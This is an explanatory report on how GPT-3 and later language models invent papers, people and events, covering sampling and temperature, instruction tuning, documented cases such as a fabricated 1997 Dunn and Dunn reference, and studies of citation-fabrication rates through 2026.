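# Invented papers, people and events in GPT-3 output, and whether "hallucination" is the right word

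## GPT-3 and how it produced text

In 2022 the language model GPT-3 produced a short student essay that cited a 1997 article by Dunn and Dunn, "Learning styles: Research and practice", in the *Journal of Research in Education*. In *Automated Essay Writing*, Sharples (2022) checked the reference and found that the article did not exist.

People came to call output like this "hallucination", and psychiatrists, philosophers, linguists and computer scientists have since argued about whether the word fits. Much of the argument depends on what the program was doing when it produced such output, and the procedure it followed is well understood.

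### The model and its users

GPT-3 was a language model, a program that computes which words are likely to come next in a text. Brown, Mann and colleagues at the company OpenAI described it in May 2020 in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. They trained eight models of increasing size and called the largest GPT-3. It had 175 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens, the words or parts of words that the model processes and generates as single units. About 60% of the training text came from a filtered crawl of the web from 2016 to 2019, and 22% from web pages that OpenAI had gathered by scraping links. Two collections of books supplied 8% each and English Wikipedia 3%. OpenAI weighted these sources by quality rather than size, so training passed over Wikipedia more than three times but covered less than half of the web crawl. A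 fact that appeared on only one obscure web page may therefore never have been used in training.

OpenAI opened the model to outsiders on 11 June 2020 through an API, an interface that lets other software send text in and get text back (OpenAI, 2020). Outsiders had to apply at first, and a July 2020 news story, *OpenAI’s new language generator GPT-3 is shockingly good*, described the company as "drip-feeding" the software to selected applicants. By March 2021, more than 300 applications ran on the model and it was generating 4.5 billion words a day, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑3 powers the next generation of apps* (2021). OpenAI dropped the waiting list for developers in supported countries on 18 November 2021 (OpenAI, 2021).

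OpenAI also ran the Playground, a web page with a text box where people could try GPT-3 without programming. Sharples described the steps in 2022. A user typed a prompt, such as an essay title, set a maximum length and clicked Submit, and the continuation appeared a few seconds later. An essay cost around 50 US cents. The prompt did not have to be a question or a request. Sharples typed the first half of a sentence, and GPT-3 completed it and then wrote the essay.

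### One token at a time

At each step the model takes in the text so far and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, some 50,000 of them. Wolfram (2023), explaining the later system ChatGPT, which works the same way at this level, describes the result as a ranked list of words that might follow, each with its probability. Take a text that has just reached "Dunn, R., & Dunn, K. (" and needs a year. The list might look like this, with figures made up for illustration and the long tail of unlikely tokens cut off:

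| Candidate next token | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1993 | 30% | 40% | 100% |
| 1992 | 25% | 28% | 0% |
| 1978 | 20% | 18% | 0% |
| 1997 | 15% | 10% | 0% |
| 1989 | 10% | 4% | 0% |

At temperature 1, the program samples the next token, meaning it draws one at random in proportion to the probabilities, so 1997 comes up about 15 times in 100. The program then adds the token to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. If the program drew 1997, the model next computes what tends to follow "Dunn, R., & Dunn, K. (1997", and the process continues through a matching title, journal and page numbers. No later step checks the year. The 2020 model could take in at most 2,048 tokens at once, including the prompt.

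The user can change a setting called the temperature, T. The program raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to one. At T = 0.5 it squares each probability before rescaling, so 0.30 for 1993 becomes 0.09 and 0.15 for 1997 becomes 0.0225. This makes 1993 four times as likely as 1997 instead of twice as likely. At a temperature of zero the program always picks the most likely token, which researchers call greedy decoding. At higher settings the same prompt is likely to give a different text each time. Wolfram settled on 0.8 for essays, as he reports in *What Is ChatGPT Doing and Why Does It Work?* (2023).

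Random sampling can't explain all of the false statements. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) tested GPT-3 and other models on 817 questions at temperature zero, which removes random sampling. With the most favourable prompt, GPT-3 avoided false statements on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for a person with internet access. The questions were designed to elicit false answers, so the results don't give a general error rate, but they do show that GPT-3 can produce many false statements at this setting. In the table above, too, temperature zero gives 1993 every time, whether or not the Dunns published the article that year.

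The probabilities come from training. The model receives a stretch of real text and computes a probability for each possible next token. The penalty is −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.15 gives a penalty of about 1.9, and a probability of 0.30 gives about 1.2. The training program adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the penalty, then repeats this across the whole training text. It uses the same formula for a sentence from a novel as for a sentence from an encyclopedia. Truth affects the probabilities only through the text, so a true statement becomes likely where people mostly write it.

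### No search engine and no database of papers

The 2020 version of GPT-3 could not look anything up, so whatever it produced about the world came from its parameters and the prompt. Researchers call this closed-book answering. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, Brown and colleagues measured 71.2% correct answers when the prompt included worked examples, compared with 68.0% for a system that could search 21 million documents. On Natural Questions, which tends to ask for finer detail from Wikipedia, GPT-3 scored 29.9% and the searching system 44.5%.

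GPT-3 produced true and false answers by the same procedure. In *Giving GPT-3 a Turing Test*, Kevin Lacker (2020), a programmer with early access, began each session with five human-written pairs of questions and answers, then added a question of his own. When he asked who was president of the United States in 1801, the model correctly produced Thomas Jefferson. For 1700, it produced William Penn in a sentence of the same form, although the United States did not exist then. Lacker found the error rather impressive, since Penn was a prominent political figure in the colonies at about that time. The probabilities behind "Penn" may have been more spread out than those behind "Jefferson", but a reader could not see that from the text alone.

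Brown and colleagues gave GPT-3 headlines from real news stories and had it generate the articles. The models had "no access to the specific facts" behind a headline, as the researchers warned, so GPT-3 had to fill in the article without them.

### Which system people mean by "GPT-3"

Reports often use the name "GPT-3" for systems that behave quite differently from the 2020 model. That was a base model, trained only to predict the next token, and it continued a request as readily as any other text. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions*, from January 2022, gives the example of a request to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old in a few sentences. GPT-3 continues with similar requests about gravity, relativity and the big bang. This is a reasonable continuation, since the original request could well belong to a list of exercises. Users who wanted an answer had to write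 a prompt that an answer was likely to follow, as Lacker did with his question-and-answer pairs.

Further training changed this. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired about 40 contractors to write good answers to prompts, and trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers. The contractors then ranked several outputs for the same prompt, and the team trained a second model, the reward model, to predict which output a contractor would prefer. Finally, the team used reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, to adjust the language model so that its outputs scored higher with the reward model. They call this method reinforcement learning from human feedback. "Instruction tuning" often means only the first step, but below it means any further training that makes a base model follow requests, with or without the human rankings.

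The resulting models, called InstructGPT, still produce one token at a time from a list of probabilities, but tuning shifts those probabilities. Contractors preferred the outputs of the largest InstructGPT model to those of GPT-3 about 85% of the time. In tasks where the output should contain only information from a supplied text, InstructGPT models added other information in 21% of cases, compared with 41% for GPT-3. When OpenAI made these models the default on its API in January 2022, it acknowledged that they still "make up facts".

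Four names matter for reading the evidence:

| Name | First available | Training after next-token prediction |
|---|---|---|
| davinci, the GPT-3 of the 2020 paper | June 2020 | None |
| text-davinci-002 | 2022 | Imitation of human-written answers and of highly scored model outputs |
| text-davinci-003 | November 2022 | Reinforcement learning from human feedback |
| ChatGPT | November 2022 | Example conversations, then reinforcement learning from human rankings |

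The labels "GPT-3" and "GPT-3.5" were used inconsistently from the start. VentureBeat, reporting the launch of text-davinci-003, placed it in both the "GPT-3 family" and the "GPT-3.5 series" in one sentence. ChatGPT, released the same week, was tuned for conversation from a GPT-3.5 model. OpenAI (2022) compared it with InstructGPT using a request to tell about Christopher Columbus coming to the US in 2015. InstructGPT's answer described Columbus as very excited to be there. ChatGPT's answer noted that he died in 1506, then offered to pretend he had made the trip. OpenAI also warned that ChatGPT sometimes wrote "plausible-sounding but incorrect" answers.

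In his essay, Sharples calls the program simply GPT-3, without saying which version he used. But he could set the output length to as much as 4,000 tokens, nearly twice what the 2020 model could handle, so he was probably using text-davinci-002. The fake reference, the best-known kind of GPT-3 fabrication, therefore did not depend on using the base model without further training.

Nobody can settle such questions by running the old prompts through OpenAI again, so the evidence about early GPT-3 is limited to what people saved at the time. OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists 4 January 2024 as the shutdown date for davinci, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003. The replacement for davinci was davinci-002, a base model unrelated to text-davinci-002 despite the similar name. Its shutdown date was 28 September 2026.

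### Four kinds of false output

People use "hallucination" for almost anything false that a language model produces. The word covers at least four different things, and an explanation of one may not apply to another.

- An invented thing: the output presents a paper, person, event or quotation that never existed as real. In one of the news articles that Brown and colleagues generated, the actor Joaquin Phoenix had appeared at the Golden Globes with a paper bag over his head. The term for this below is "fabrication", which implies no intent.
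- A false claim about a real thing: another of those articles has the United Methodist Church splitting in 1968, the year in which two churches merged to form it.
- A repeated popular misconception: when Lin and colleagues asked what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot, GPT-3 answered that you may develop arthritis.
- A reasoning mistake: GPT-3 gave 14812 as the product of 1241 and 123, as Lin and colleagues report. The correct figure is 152,643.

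The boundaries between these categories are slightly unclear. The Methodist split of 1968 could be called an invented event, but it counts here as a false claim because something real did happen to those churches that year and the article had it backwards. Readers seem to have been unable to notice the error. The article was the hardest of the experiment's GPT-3 articles to recognise as machine-made, and only 12% of judgements were correct.

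Lin and colleagues argue that the model gets multiplication wrong because it has not learned the patterns in its training text well enough, but gives the arthritis answer because it has learned them well, since people do write that. Lin and colleagues call answers of the second kind "imitative falsehoods" and expected larger models to produce more of them. In their tests, the largest models were generally the least truthful. Asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 described what mirrors are, while the largest answered that you get seven years of bad luck. Some of this trend may reflect how they chose the questions, since they removed those that the largest GPT-3 consistently got right. But the same trend appeared in GPT-Neo/J, a separate family of models that were not used to filter the questions.

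An invented reference fits neither account very well. The 1997 article is unlikely to have been a common error on the web that a model could pick up, but its title, journal and page range were the kind of text that usually follows two authors and a year.

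## Invented papers, people and events in early GPT-3 output

Mike Sharples, a professor of educational technology at the Open University in Britain, generated the essay with the Dunn and Dunn reference in the spring of 2022. He was looking for ways to promote a book about computers as storytellers, and he realized that students could use the same programs for their coursework. He had written about the result online by 17 May, and his journal article followed in August.

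### Papers

Sharples typed "The construct of 'learning styles' is problematic because" and GPT-3 wrote the rest, about 400 words with a subheading. He published the first attempt rather than choosing the oddest of several. Halfway through, the essay cites "Dunn and Dunn (1997)" as a review of research, then a sentence later describes the same work as an experiment in which students fell into one category of learner under one kind of teaching and another category under a different kind. It then mentions a follow-up study, followed by a finding that older students fit several categories more often than younger ones.

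The essay had no reference list at this point. Sharples added the word "References" to the end of the text and resubmitted it, and GPT-3 produced the entry for the 1997 article. The authors' surnames and the year were already in the prompt because GPT-3 had put them in the essay. It supplied the authors' initials, a title, a journal, a volume and issue number, and the pages.

The Dunns are real researchers who published work on learning styles, but Sharples could find no study in which they concluded, as the essay claims, that learning styles are flexible. The experiment, the follow-up and the difference between age groups all seem to be invented too, so a teacher who crossed out the reference would still be left with a false account of the Dunns' findings.

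Sharples reports that the journal *Research in Education* had no issue 7(2) in 1997 and that the Dunns did not publish their learning-styles research there. But the reference names a different journal, the *Journal of Research in Education*, so his check doesn't show whether that journal had an issue with that number. This gap matters little, since an existing issue would only mean that one more part of the reference was real. His failed search for the study itself is better evidence that the reference was invented.

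The fake reference was the easiest way to spot that the essay was machine-written, because it was the only part that a reader could look up and find missing. Sharples searched for the essay's sentences on Google and found that they were all original, and two plagiarism detectors each rated the text as more than 95% original. He told Crawford (2022), in *AI writing has entered a new dimension*, that the coherence of GPT-3's short stories had surprised him. When he moved on to essays and academic papers, he was "shocked that the program made up fake references".

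Sharples produced one of those academic papers as an exercise for the journal that published his article, the *International Journal of Artificial Intelligence in Education*. He randomly picked the title of a real paper from the journal, about modelling languages in science teaching. From the title alone, GPT-3 wrote three different abstracts, and he chose one that described a review paper. He then added the heading "Introduction" and had GPT-3 write the paper, and did the same with "Discussion" and "References". GPT-3 formatted the references neatly in American Psychological Association (APA) style. Finally, he submitted only the abstract and asked for a new title, and GPT-3 wrote "Using Domain-Specific Modeling Languages to Support Science Learning: A Review of the Literature".

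The result was 2,200 words long and took less than five minutes. Sharples thought an editor would probably reject it. He doesn't report how many of its references were real. Even if they all were, it would not have been a literature review, because a review is supposed to report what its writer found in other papers, and GPT-3 had no papers to consult.

In the online forum discussion *GPT-3 thread on productivity hacks*, a user looked up two references that GPT-3 had supplied. The first had a title that did not exist, and its link led to an unrelated paper on arXiv, a server where researchers post papers. The second was a real paper with no bearing on the subject. Another user replied that it was remarkable for GPT-3 to get references right even some of the time. The second reference isn't a fabrication in the sense used here, because the paper exists. Checking only that it exists would not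 reveal the problem, so a reader would have to open it.

### Events

Unlike Sharples's opening phrase, the question in the best-known case of an invented event contained a falsehood. In 2022 Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, published an article in the *Economist* that included questions he and David Bender had put to GPT-3. They asked when Egypt had crossed the Golden Gate Bridge for the second time, and GPT-3 answered with a date. They asked for the world record for walking across the English Channel, and it answered 18 hours and 33 minutes.

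Hofstadter took such answers as evidence of a hollowness behind the fluent text. The wiki page *Douglas Hofstadter* summarizes the finding more mildly as "straight answers to silly questions". Users soon showed that GPT-3 did better when the prompt warned it about nonsense. Hofstadter later revised his opinion of such systems, according to *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on Deep Learning and AI*, which draws on a June 2023 podcast interview.

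Hofstadter and Bender made up Egypt's journey in their question, and GPT-3 added a date. Their Channel question is more reasonable than it looks. A commenter on *Contra Hofstadter on GPT-3 nonsense*, an online reply to the article, pointed out that somebody has crossed the Channel on foot. An asylum seeker walked through the tunnel in about 11 hours, and the authorities prosecuted him for it. If walking through the tunnel counts, the question has an answer, and GPT-3 got it wrong by making up a time, which it gave to the minute.

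The origin of an earlier invention, from August 2020, is better documented. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and entrepreneur, and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, wanted to test GPT-3's common sense. OpenAI had not given them access, so a colleague, Douglas Summers-Stay, ran their prompts. Marcus and Davis published all 157 tests in *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning*, with the prompt, output and settings for each.

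In one prompt, someone at a party pours a glass of lemonade, finds it too sour, adds sugar and stirs it with a cigarette because there is no spoon. The prompt ends with this turning out to be a bad idea. In GPT-3's continuation, the cigarette falls on the floor, and a new paragraph begins, "That's when he decided to start the Cremation Association of North America". The same sentence describes the association as a major cremation provider with 145 locations.

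The Cremation Association of North America is a real trade association, but GPT-3 invented the story of its founding over a glass of lemonade and included an exact figure. Marcus and Davis reasonably dismissed the passage as irrelevant nonsense. Summers-Stay had set the temperature to 0.7. At temperature zero, the same prompt produced a cigarette butt stuck in the glass and a straw that broke in the attempt to fish it out, with no mention of cremation. The prompt was a story, so readers had no particular reason to believe what followed, but the sentence about the association would look normal in a company profile.

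The discussion under *Contra Hofstadter on GPT-3 nonsense* contains a more ordinary example. Commenters asked text-davinci-002 whether Erasmus Darwin, Charles Darwin's grandfather, ever visited the Channel Islands. One commenter got "Yes" in a first run and "No" in a later one with a slightly different prompt. A second commenter used the "best of" setting, which generated 20 answers and returned only the most probable one. That answer was roughly that there is no record of such a visit. This commenter thought a visit unlikely but could not rule it out, so the "Yes" may be true. But GPT-3 produced it with nothing to support it, and it would have been easy to copy into a biography.

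### People

The same commenters asked for the names of Warren Harding's great-grandparents. Harding was president of the United States from 1921 to 1923. The prompt told the model to answer real questions and to reply "yo be real" to nonsense. One commenter ran it repeatedly at a temperature of 0.7 and saved these answers:

- Amos and Abigail Harding
- Amos and Arvilla Harding
- George Tryon Harding and Phoebe Dickerson
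- "yo be real"

With the "best of" setting at 20 and the temperature at 1, the answer was Amos Nevins and Asenath Hoyt.

The commenter then compared the names with Wikipedia. George Tryon Harding and Phoebe Dickerson were the president's parents. Amos Harding was a great-great-grandfather, who appears in the article because he had tried to explain away a rumour about the family's ancestry. So GPT-3 had produced real relatives from the wrong generations. Nevins and Hoyt do not fit this pattern. According to the family tree that the commenter consulted, the surnames on the four sides of the family were Harding, Crawford, Dickerson and Van Kirk, so no great-grandfather was called Nevins.

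Everyone has eight great-grandparents, so one couple was an incomplete answer. The commenter added a comma after the last answer to see what else would come. GPT-3 assigned Nevins and Hoyt to the father's side and then gave "Philetus and Polly (or Mary) Harding" on the mother's side, although the mother was born a Dickerson. Polly is an old pet form of Mary, and a genealogist with two conflicting documents might well write the name that way, but GPT-3 had no documents to draw on.

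In the output, President Harding has a great-grandfather named Amos Nevins. No such great-grandfather existed. Someone named Amos Nevins may well have lived in nineteenth-century America, so whether he counts as an invented person depends a little on what one means by "invented".

More often, GPT-3 made up biographical details about real people. Walter (2022), in *A Case Report On The "A.I. Locked-In Problem"*, asked GPT-3 who Justin Bieber was, and it answered that he was a Canadian singer, songwriter and actor. It then gave the same description for Selena Gomez, who is American. When Walter restarted the program and asked again, GPT-3 got both nationalities right, so it was able to produce the correct answer. Later in that conversation, it began repeating itself again, giving every name the same description, including Josh Walter, the author's stage name. In an earlier conversation, GPT-3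 had answered that it did not know him.

Another user tested GPT-3 on people less famous in the English-speaking world. It correctly identified a politician with some 33,000 Google results as Estonian, but described them as a software developer. By the definitions used here, the Estonian developer and the Canadian Gomez are false claims about real people rather than fabrications. This distinction affects how a reader would find the error, because a search for the name finds a real person and only the details are wrong.

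### Conversations and missing texts

A model can also write as if it had met somebody. Beth Barnes, an AI safety researcher, mentions this in *'simulator' framing and confusions about LLMs*, a post about language models in general. One of her two example sentences is about a blog post the writer published yesterday, and the other begins "I was chatting with my friend about". She gives them as illustrations rather than recorded outputs, so they are weaker evidence than Sharples's essay or the cremation company.

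Bloggers often mention conversations with friends, so a model that continues a blog post will produce such sentences too. A person who publishes the post under their own name is then reporting a conversation they never had. If the model is supposed to be answering as a computer program, it had no friend to talk to.

Invented dialogue is harmless when someone has asked for fiction. *The Generative Age* describes the fun of adding out-of-character behaviour to a scene and watching GPT-3's characters try to make sense of it. Everything they say is made up, but nobody presents it as a record of real speech, so it isn't fabrication in the sense used here. The imaginary friend is a problem because nothing in the sentence marks it as fiction.

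Barnes was more interested in a related error, which she calls "offscreen text hallucination". Her example prompt contains an introduction to a blog post about large language models, titled "The Future Of NLP" (natural language processing), but not the post itself. It ends with a question about how the post covers the history of the field. According to the answer, the post covers the field's rapid evolution over the past few decades and applications such as machine translation and document summarisation, none of which was in the prompt. Barnes suspects that models learn this partly from web pages where some text is missing, for instance because it was in an image, but the discussion of it remains.

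A reader objected that, given only a title, he would also have invented the contents, assuming that was the task. That is a reasonable reading of the prompt, but it is less comforting to a user who pasted in a link, believed the program had opened it and wanted a summary of the actual contents.

Sharples found something similar even when the full text was supplied. He gave GPT-3 the complete learning-styles essay and asked whether a human or a computer had written it. The answer correctly favoured a computer, but one of the reasons given was the essay's "very concise, bullet-point style", and the essay has no bullet points. When Sharples tried the introduction to a well-known research paper he had written, the output gave a similar verdict and mentioned its "somewhat stilted, awkward style of writing". The right answer about the essay was therefore probably luck, and at least one of the reasons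 for it was made up.

### A wrong answer with nothing invented

GPT-3 could also make serious mistakes without inventing anything. Marcus and Davis's most quoted example, from their August 2020 article *GPT-3, Bloviator*, is a prompt in which you pour yourself a glass of cranberry juice and absentmindedly add a teaspoon of grape juice. It looks okay. You have a bad cold and can't smell anything, and you are very thirsty, so you drink it. GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead."

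Grape juice is not a poison, and shops sell the two juices already mixed. The test log lists the temperature as zero, so the output did not depend on chance. When the prompt mentioned bleach instead of grape juice, the drinker only ended up in hospital. Marcus and Davis argue that GPT-3 had learned which phrases tend to follow "You are very thirsty. So you drink it" and had drawn no conclusions about the drink.

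They also found a prompt that worked. It explained that some mixtures are dangerous and others are fine, then offered a choice between the two, and GPT-3 correctly chose "safe". Even if GPT-3 had the knowledge all along and the original wording obscured it, as an optimist might conclude, Marcus and Davis argue that this is of little use to someone who doesn't know the answer, because there is no way to tell in advance which wording will work.

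The original answer may not have been a failure of reasoning, either. A distracted person who adds something to a drink and can't smell it sounds like a character in a murder mystery, and a human asked to continue the passage might well have written that the person died. Marcus and Davis counted 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed answers over all their tests, but called these totals "essentially meaningless". They had first tried their prompts on AI Dungeon, a text game that ran on a version of GPT-3, and had dropped the ones it handled well.

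The grape juice output presents no nonexistent paper, person or event as real, however one judges the drinker's death. Both juices exist, and "you" is a character in a story. The output is wrong about what happens to someone who drinks them. An explanation of how GPT-3 invented Amos Nevins therefore needn't explain the grape juice output, although people have used "hallucination" for both.

Some outputs combine dangerous advice with an invented detail. *Is Open AI cooking the books on GPT-3* (2022) reproduces a question from the economist Gary Smith, who asked whether it is safe to walk downstairs backwards with his eyes closed. GPT-3 answered that there was nothing to worry about, because "the spiral stairs curve outwards", though Smith had not mentioned spiral stairs.

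### Why the inventions were hard to spot

GPT-3's inventions mostly took the form a reader would expect of the real thing. Its essays could pass as student work on a quick reading. Sharples describes a small study by the website EduRef.net in which college professors graded essays without knowing that GPT-3 had written some of them. GPT-3's law essay got a B−, while the human ones ranged from A− to F. Its research methods essay got a C, between the humans' B and D. It failed only in creative writing. The professors commented on GPT-3's essays much as they did on the students' work.

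The real names made a quick check misleading. A search for the Dunns turns up two researchers on learning styles, and a search for Amos Harding turns up an ancestor of the president. Both results seem to confirm the output unless the reader also looks for the particular study or counts the generations.

Readers also could not use tone to tell which answers were false. Most of the false answers expressed no doubt, and GPT-3 sometimes used cautious wording for details it had invented, as with "Polly (or Mary)". The answer about the bullet-point style began with "It is difficult to say for certain", which sounds like somebody who had read the essay closely.

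Even a careful reader could miss such an error. The commenter who traced Harding's family also asked GPT-3 how many chromosomes a ginkgo cell has. It answered 40, and the commenter counted this among the easy questions it had got right. Another commenter checked a website about the ginkgo genome and found 12 pairs, or 24 chromosomes.

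## How often models invent references

Saved outputs can't show how often GPT-3 and its successors invented papers, because people tend to save the strange ones. To get a rate, researchers give a model a fixed set of prompts and check every reference it produces. They also need a rule for what counts as fabricated, and the choice of rule can greatly change the rate.

McGowan, Gui and colleagues (2023), in *ChatGPT and Bard exhibit spontaneous citation fabrication during psychiatry literature search*, obtained 35 references from ChatGPT in March 2023. Only two were real. Another 12 resembled actual papers but had errors such as the wrong authors, journal or year, and the other 21 were plausible mixtures of several existing papers. The fabrication rate is 94% if both groups count as fabricated, or 60% if only the mixtures do.

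### What counts as fabricated

In *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT*, Walters and Wilder (2023) treated a reference as real if they could find a work with the same or nearly the same title and authors. They counted a wrong year, journal or page number as an error in a reference to a real work. In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used only the title to decide whether a reference was fabricated. They counted a real title with invented authors as a reference to a real paper, but recorded the authors as wrong.

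The strictest rule for what counts as a hallucinated reference comes from GPTZero, a company that sells software for detecting AI-written text. *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*, by Shmatko, Adam and colleagues, lists a reference to a paper on "multistep soft reasoning" as a "hallucination". The paper exists, but the reference left out two of its authors, added another, and gave the wrong conference and year. In this report's terms, that is a false claim about a real paper.

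It is also hard to show that a paper doesn't exist, since a failed search may only mean that the database is incomplete. Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *GhostCite*, ran software over 2.2 million references from 56,381 published papers on AI and computer security. It flagged 2,530 references whose titles had no close match. Sixteen research assistants spent about a month checking these by hand and found that 1,301, more than half, were valid. Another 490 pointed to websites and other non-academic sources. The remaining 739 were invalid, and 603 of those could not be traced at all.

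The most convincing check is to look for the paper where it was supposedly published. A paper called "Heimdallr" was cited as part of the proceedings of a 2021 conference, so Xu and colleagues went through the complete proceedings and confirmed that it wasn't there. Walters and Wilder did the same with journal issues. This works less well for a reference that gives only "preprint, 2024", like one on GPTZero's list, because there is no table of contents to check.

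### ChatGPT in 2023

In April 2023, Walters and Wilder used ChatGPT to have GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each write short papers on the same 42 topics. They chose broad subjects that a first-year student might write about, such as the purpose of Stonehenge and the effect of Brexit on the British economy. They asked for at least five scholarly sources in each paper, and the 84 papers contained 636 references.

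| | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| References checked | 222 | 414 |
| Fabricated, all types | 55% | 18% |
| Fabricated, journal articles | 73% | 18% |
| Fabricated, books | 23% | 8% |
| Fabricated, book chapters | 70% | 70% |
| Real references with a substantive error | 43% | 24% |

The figures for chapters are based on only 10 references for GPT-3.5 and 23 for GPT-4. Overall, about 26% of GPT-3.5's references and 62% of GPT-4's were real and free of substantive errors. The most common errors were wrong dates and wrong volume, issue or page numbers.

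Almost all of the fabricated articles named a journal that exists, so a familiar journal name was little evidence that an article was real. A link was no reassurance either, since GPT-3.5 supplied one for 18% of its fabricated references but only 5% of its real ones. One of the papers it generated did include a warning that the bibliography entries were samples and "not meant to represent actual sources".

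In six earlier studies that Walters and Wilder collected, the share of references that were fabricated ranged from 17% to 94%. The highest rate came from a sample of only 18 geography references. Across all six studies, 51% of the 732 references were fabricated.

For the economics study *ChatGPT Hallucinates Non-existent Citations* (2024), Buchanan, Hill and Shapoval based their prompts on every topic in the *Journal of Economic Literature*'s subject classification. More than 30% of GPT-3.5's references did not exist, a result Buchanan and Shapoval first released in June 2023. GPT-4 did only slightly better, a much smaller improvement than Walters and Wilder measured. The topics may explain part of the difference. According to the summary in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026), reliability in the economics tests fell as the prompts became more specialised.

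A later experiment on mental health research also suggests that the fabrication rate depends on the topic. In *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, GPT-4o fabricated 35 of 176 references, or about 20%, with rates ranging from 6% to 29% across topics. The researchers had expected fewer fabrications for major depression, a widely known condition, than for less familiar ones such as body dysmorphic disorder.

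### Measurements of GPT-3 itself

Few studies have counted how often GPT-3 itself invents references. According to *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations* (2026), Agrawal and colleagues tested GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4 and found that error rates fell from over 70% to under 50% as the models became more advanced.

The better-known figures for GPT-3, 41% before instruction tuning and 21% after it, measure how often its outputs added details missing from a supplied text, rather than how often it invented references. Contractors working for Ouyang and colleagues marked each output yes or no for "hallucination", so an output with one added detail counts the same as an output with ten. The added detail doesn't have to be false. A summary that correctly gave a politician's year of birth would count if the original had left it out. An invented article in an essay written from a title alone would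 not count, because the figures cover only tasks with a supplied text.

The fall by about half is still good evidence that tuning helped with these tasks. It may overstate the benefit somewhat, because Ouyang and colleagues took most of their prompts from people already using early InstructGPT models. They acknowledge that such prompts probably put GPT-3 at a disadvantage. Summarising, extracting information and answering questions from a supplied text made up less than 9% of the prompts in one of their main datasets, so the percentages don't describe GPT-3's output in general.

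Lin and colleagues designed TruthfulQA to test whether models repeat popular misconceptions, so it doesn't measure how often they invent references. A model could learn to avoid every misconception in the test and still invent references as often as before.

The scoring also rewards declining to answer. Lin and colleagues count an answer as truthful if it asserts nothing false, so a model that replied "No comment" to all 817 questions would get a perfect score. GPT-3's best score was 58%, but only 21% of its answers were both true and informative.

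### Rates in 2026

Topaz and colleagues published the broadest recent count in September 2026. They removed one reference from each of 69 passages in published biomedical papers and asked 26 models to supply the missing references. The models had no web search, and the newest came out in May 2026. Of 24,518 responses, 55.4% were fabricated. For the five models released in 2026, the rate was 35.3%, and 31.8% of their responses were correct in every detail the team checked.

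Individual models fabricated references in 10.2% to 98.4% of their responses. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate, and it declined to give a reference in 52.1% of its responses. When it did give one, the reference was fabricated 21.3% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 fabricated 13.0% and rarely declined. Opus 4.8 therefore gave users fewer false references overall, but a reference from Sonnet 4.5 was more likely to exist.

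Many of the remaining errors were in the authors' names. When a response had a real title and an identifier that led to the right paper, the author list was correct only about half the time. Typically the first author was right and the model had invented the others. Sonnet 4.5 gave a real title with a working identifier in 76.6% of its responses, but only 19.9% were fully correct. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest share of fully correct responses, at 54.6%.

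In 50 of the 69 passages, the missing reference was itself a published fabrication. The models hardly ever reproduced it and generally invented a different paper, which suggests that they weren't copying existing false references.

The evidence that web search reduces invented references is mixed, although a program that can look up a paper should have less need to guess. *Counting Hallucinations by Web-Enabled LLMs* (Economist Writing Every Day, 2025) reports that when the economics researchers ran their old prompts through a version of GPT-4o with web search in April 2025, at least a third of its references were not real. Xu and colleagues tested 13 models with and without online search and saw no consistent effect. Both tests used systems from 2025 or earlier, so they are weak evidence about the search tools of late 2026.

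Xu and colleagues also measured a fabrication rate of 51% for GPT-5. *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* reports a rate of only 7%, or 195 of 2,736 references, in a test based on orthopaedic guidelines. That test used the default version of ChatGPT available to ordinary users, while Xu and colleagues used an API and requested 10 to 30 computer science references at a time. Even in the orthopaedic test, fewer than half of the references were entirely correct.

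### Comparing one year with another

Comparisons between two models are safest when a single study gives both the same prompts, as Walters and Wilder did. Comparing figures from separate studies can easily lead readers to see trends that aren't there.

| Tempting comparison | Why it fails |
|---|---|
| 55% for GPT-3.5 in 2023 and 55% for 26 models in 2026, as if nothing had improved | The later figure pools large and very small models, some of them from 2023. They had to fill a particular gap in a biomedical paper, while GPT-3.5 could pick any sources on a broad topic. |
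| 18% for GPT-4 in 2023 and 51% for GPT-5 in 2025, as if newer models were worse | The first test used short papers on general subjects, and the second used long lists of references in computer science. |
| 41% for GPT-3 and 55% for GPT-3.5, as if tuning had increased invention | The first is a share of outputs that added something to a supplied text. The second is a share of references that don't exist. |

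The economics tests of 2023 and 2025 used the same prompts, which makes them unusually useful for comparison. But the researchers changed the model and added web search at the same time, so the effects of the two changes can't be separated.

The rate also depends on how recent the references are. In tests by Xu and colleagues, 28% of the references dated 2000 were invalid, compared with 99% of those dated 2025. A benchmark that requires recent papers will therefore produce a higher rate than one that allows older ones, even with the same model.

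### Invented software

Programmers face a similar problem when a model recommends a software package that nobody has published. In *Refusing the Impossible*, Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026) tested 17 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, on 270 programming requests that could not be met. Some were for mathematically impossible programs, and others named packages or features that don't exist. The models wrote code that relied on something nonexistent or impossible in 54% of responses and refused in 31%.

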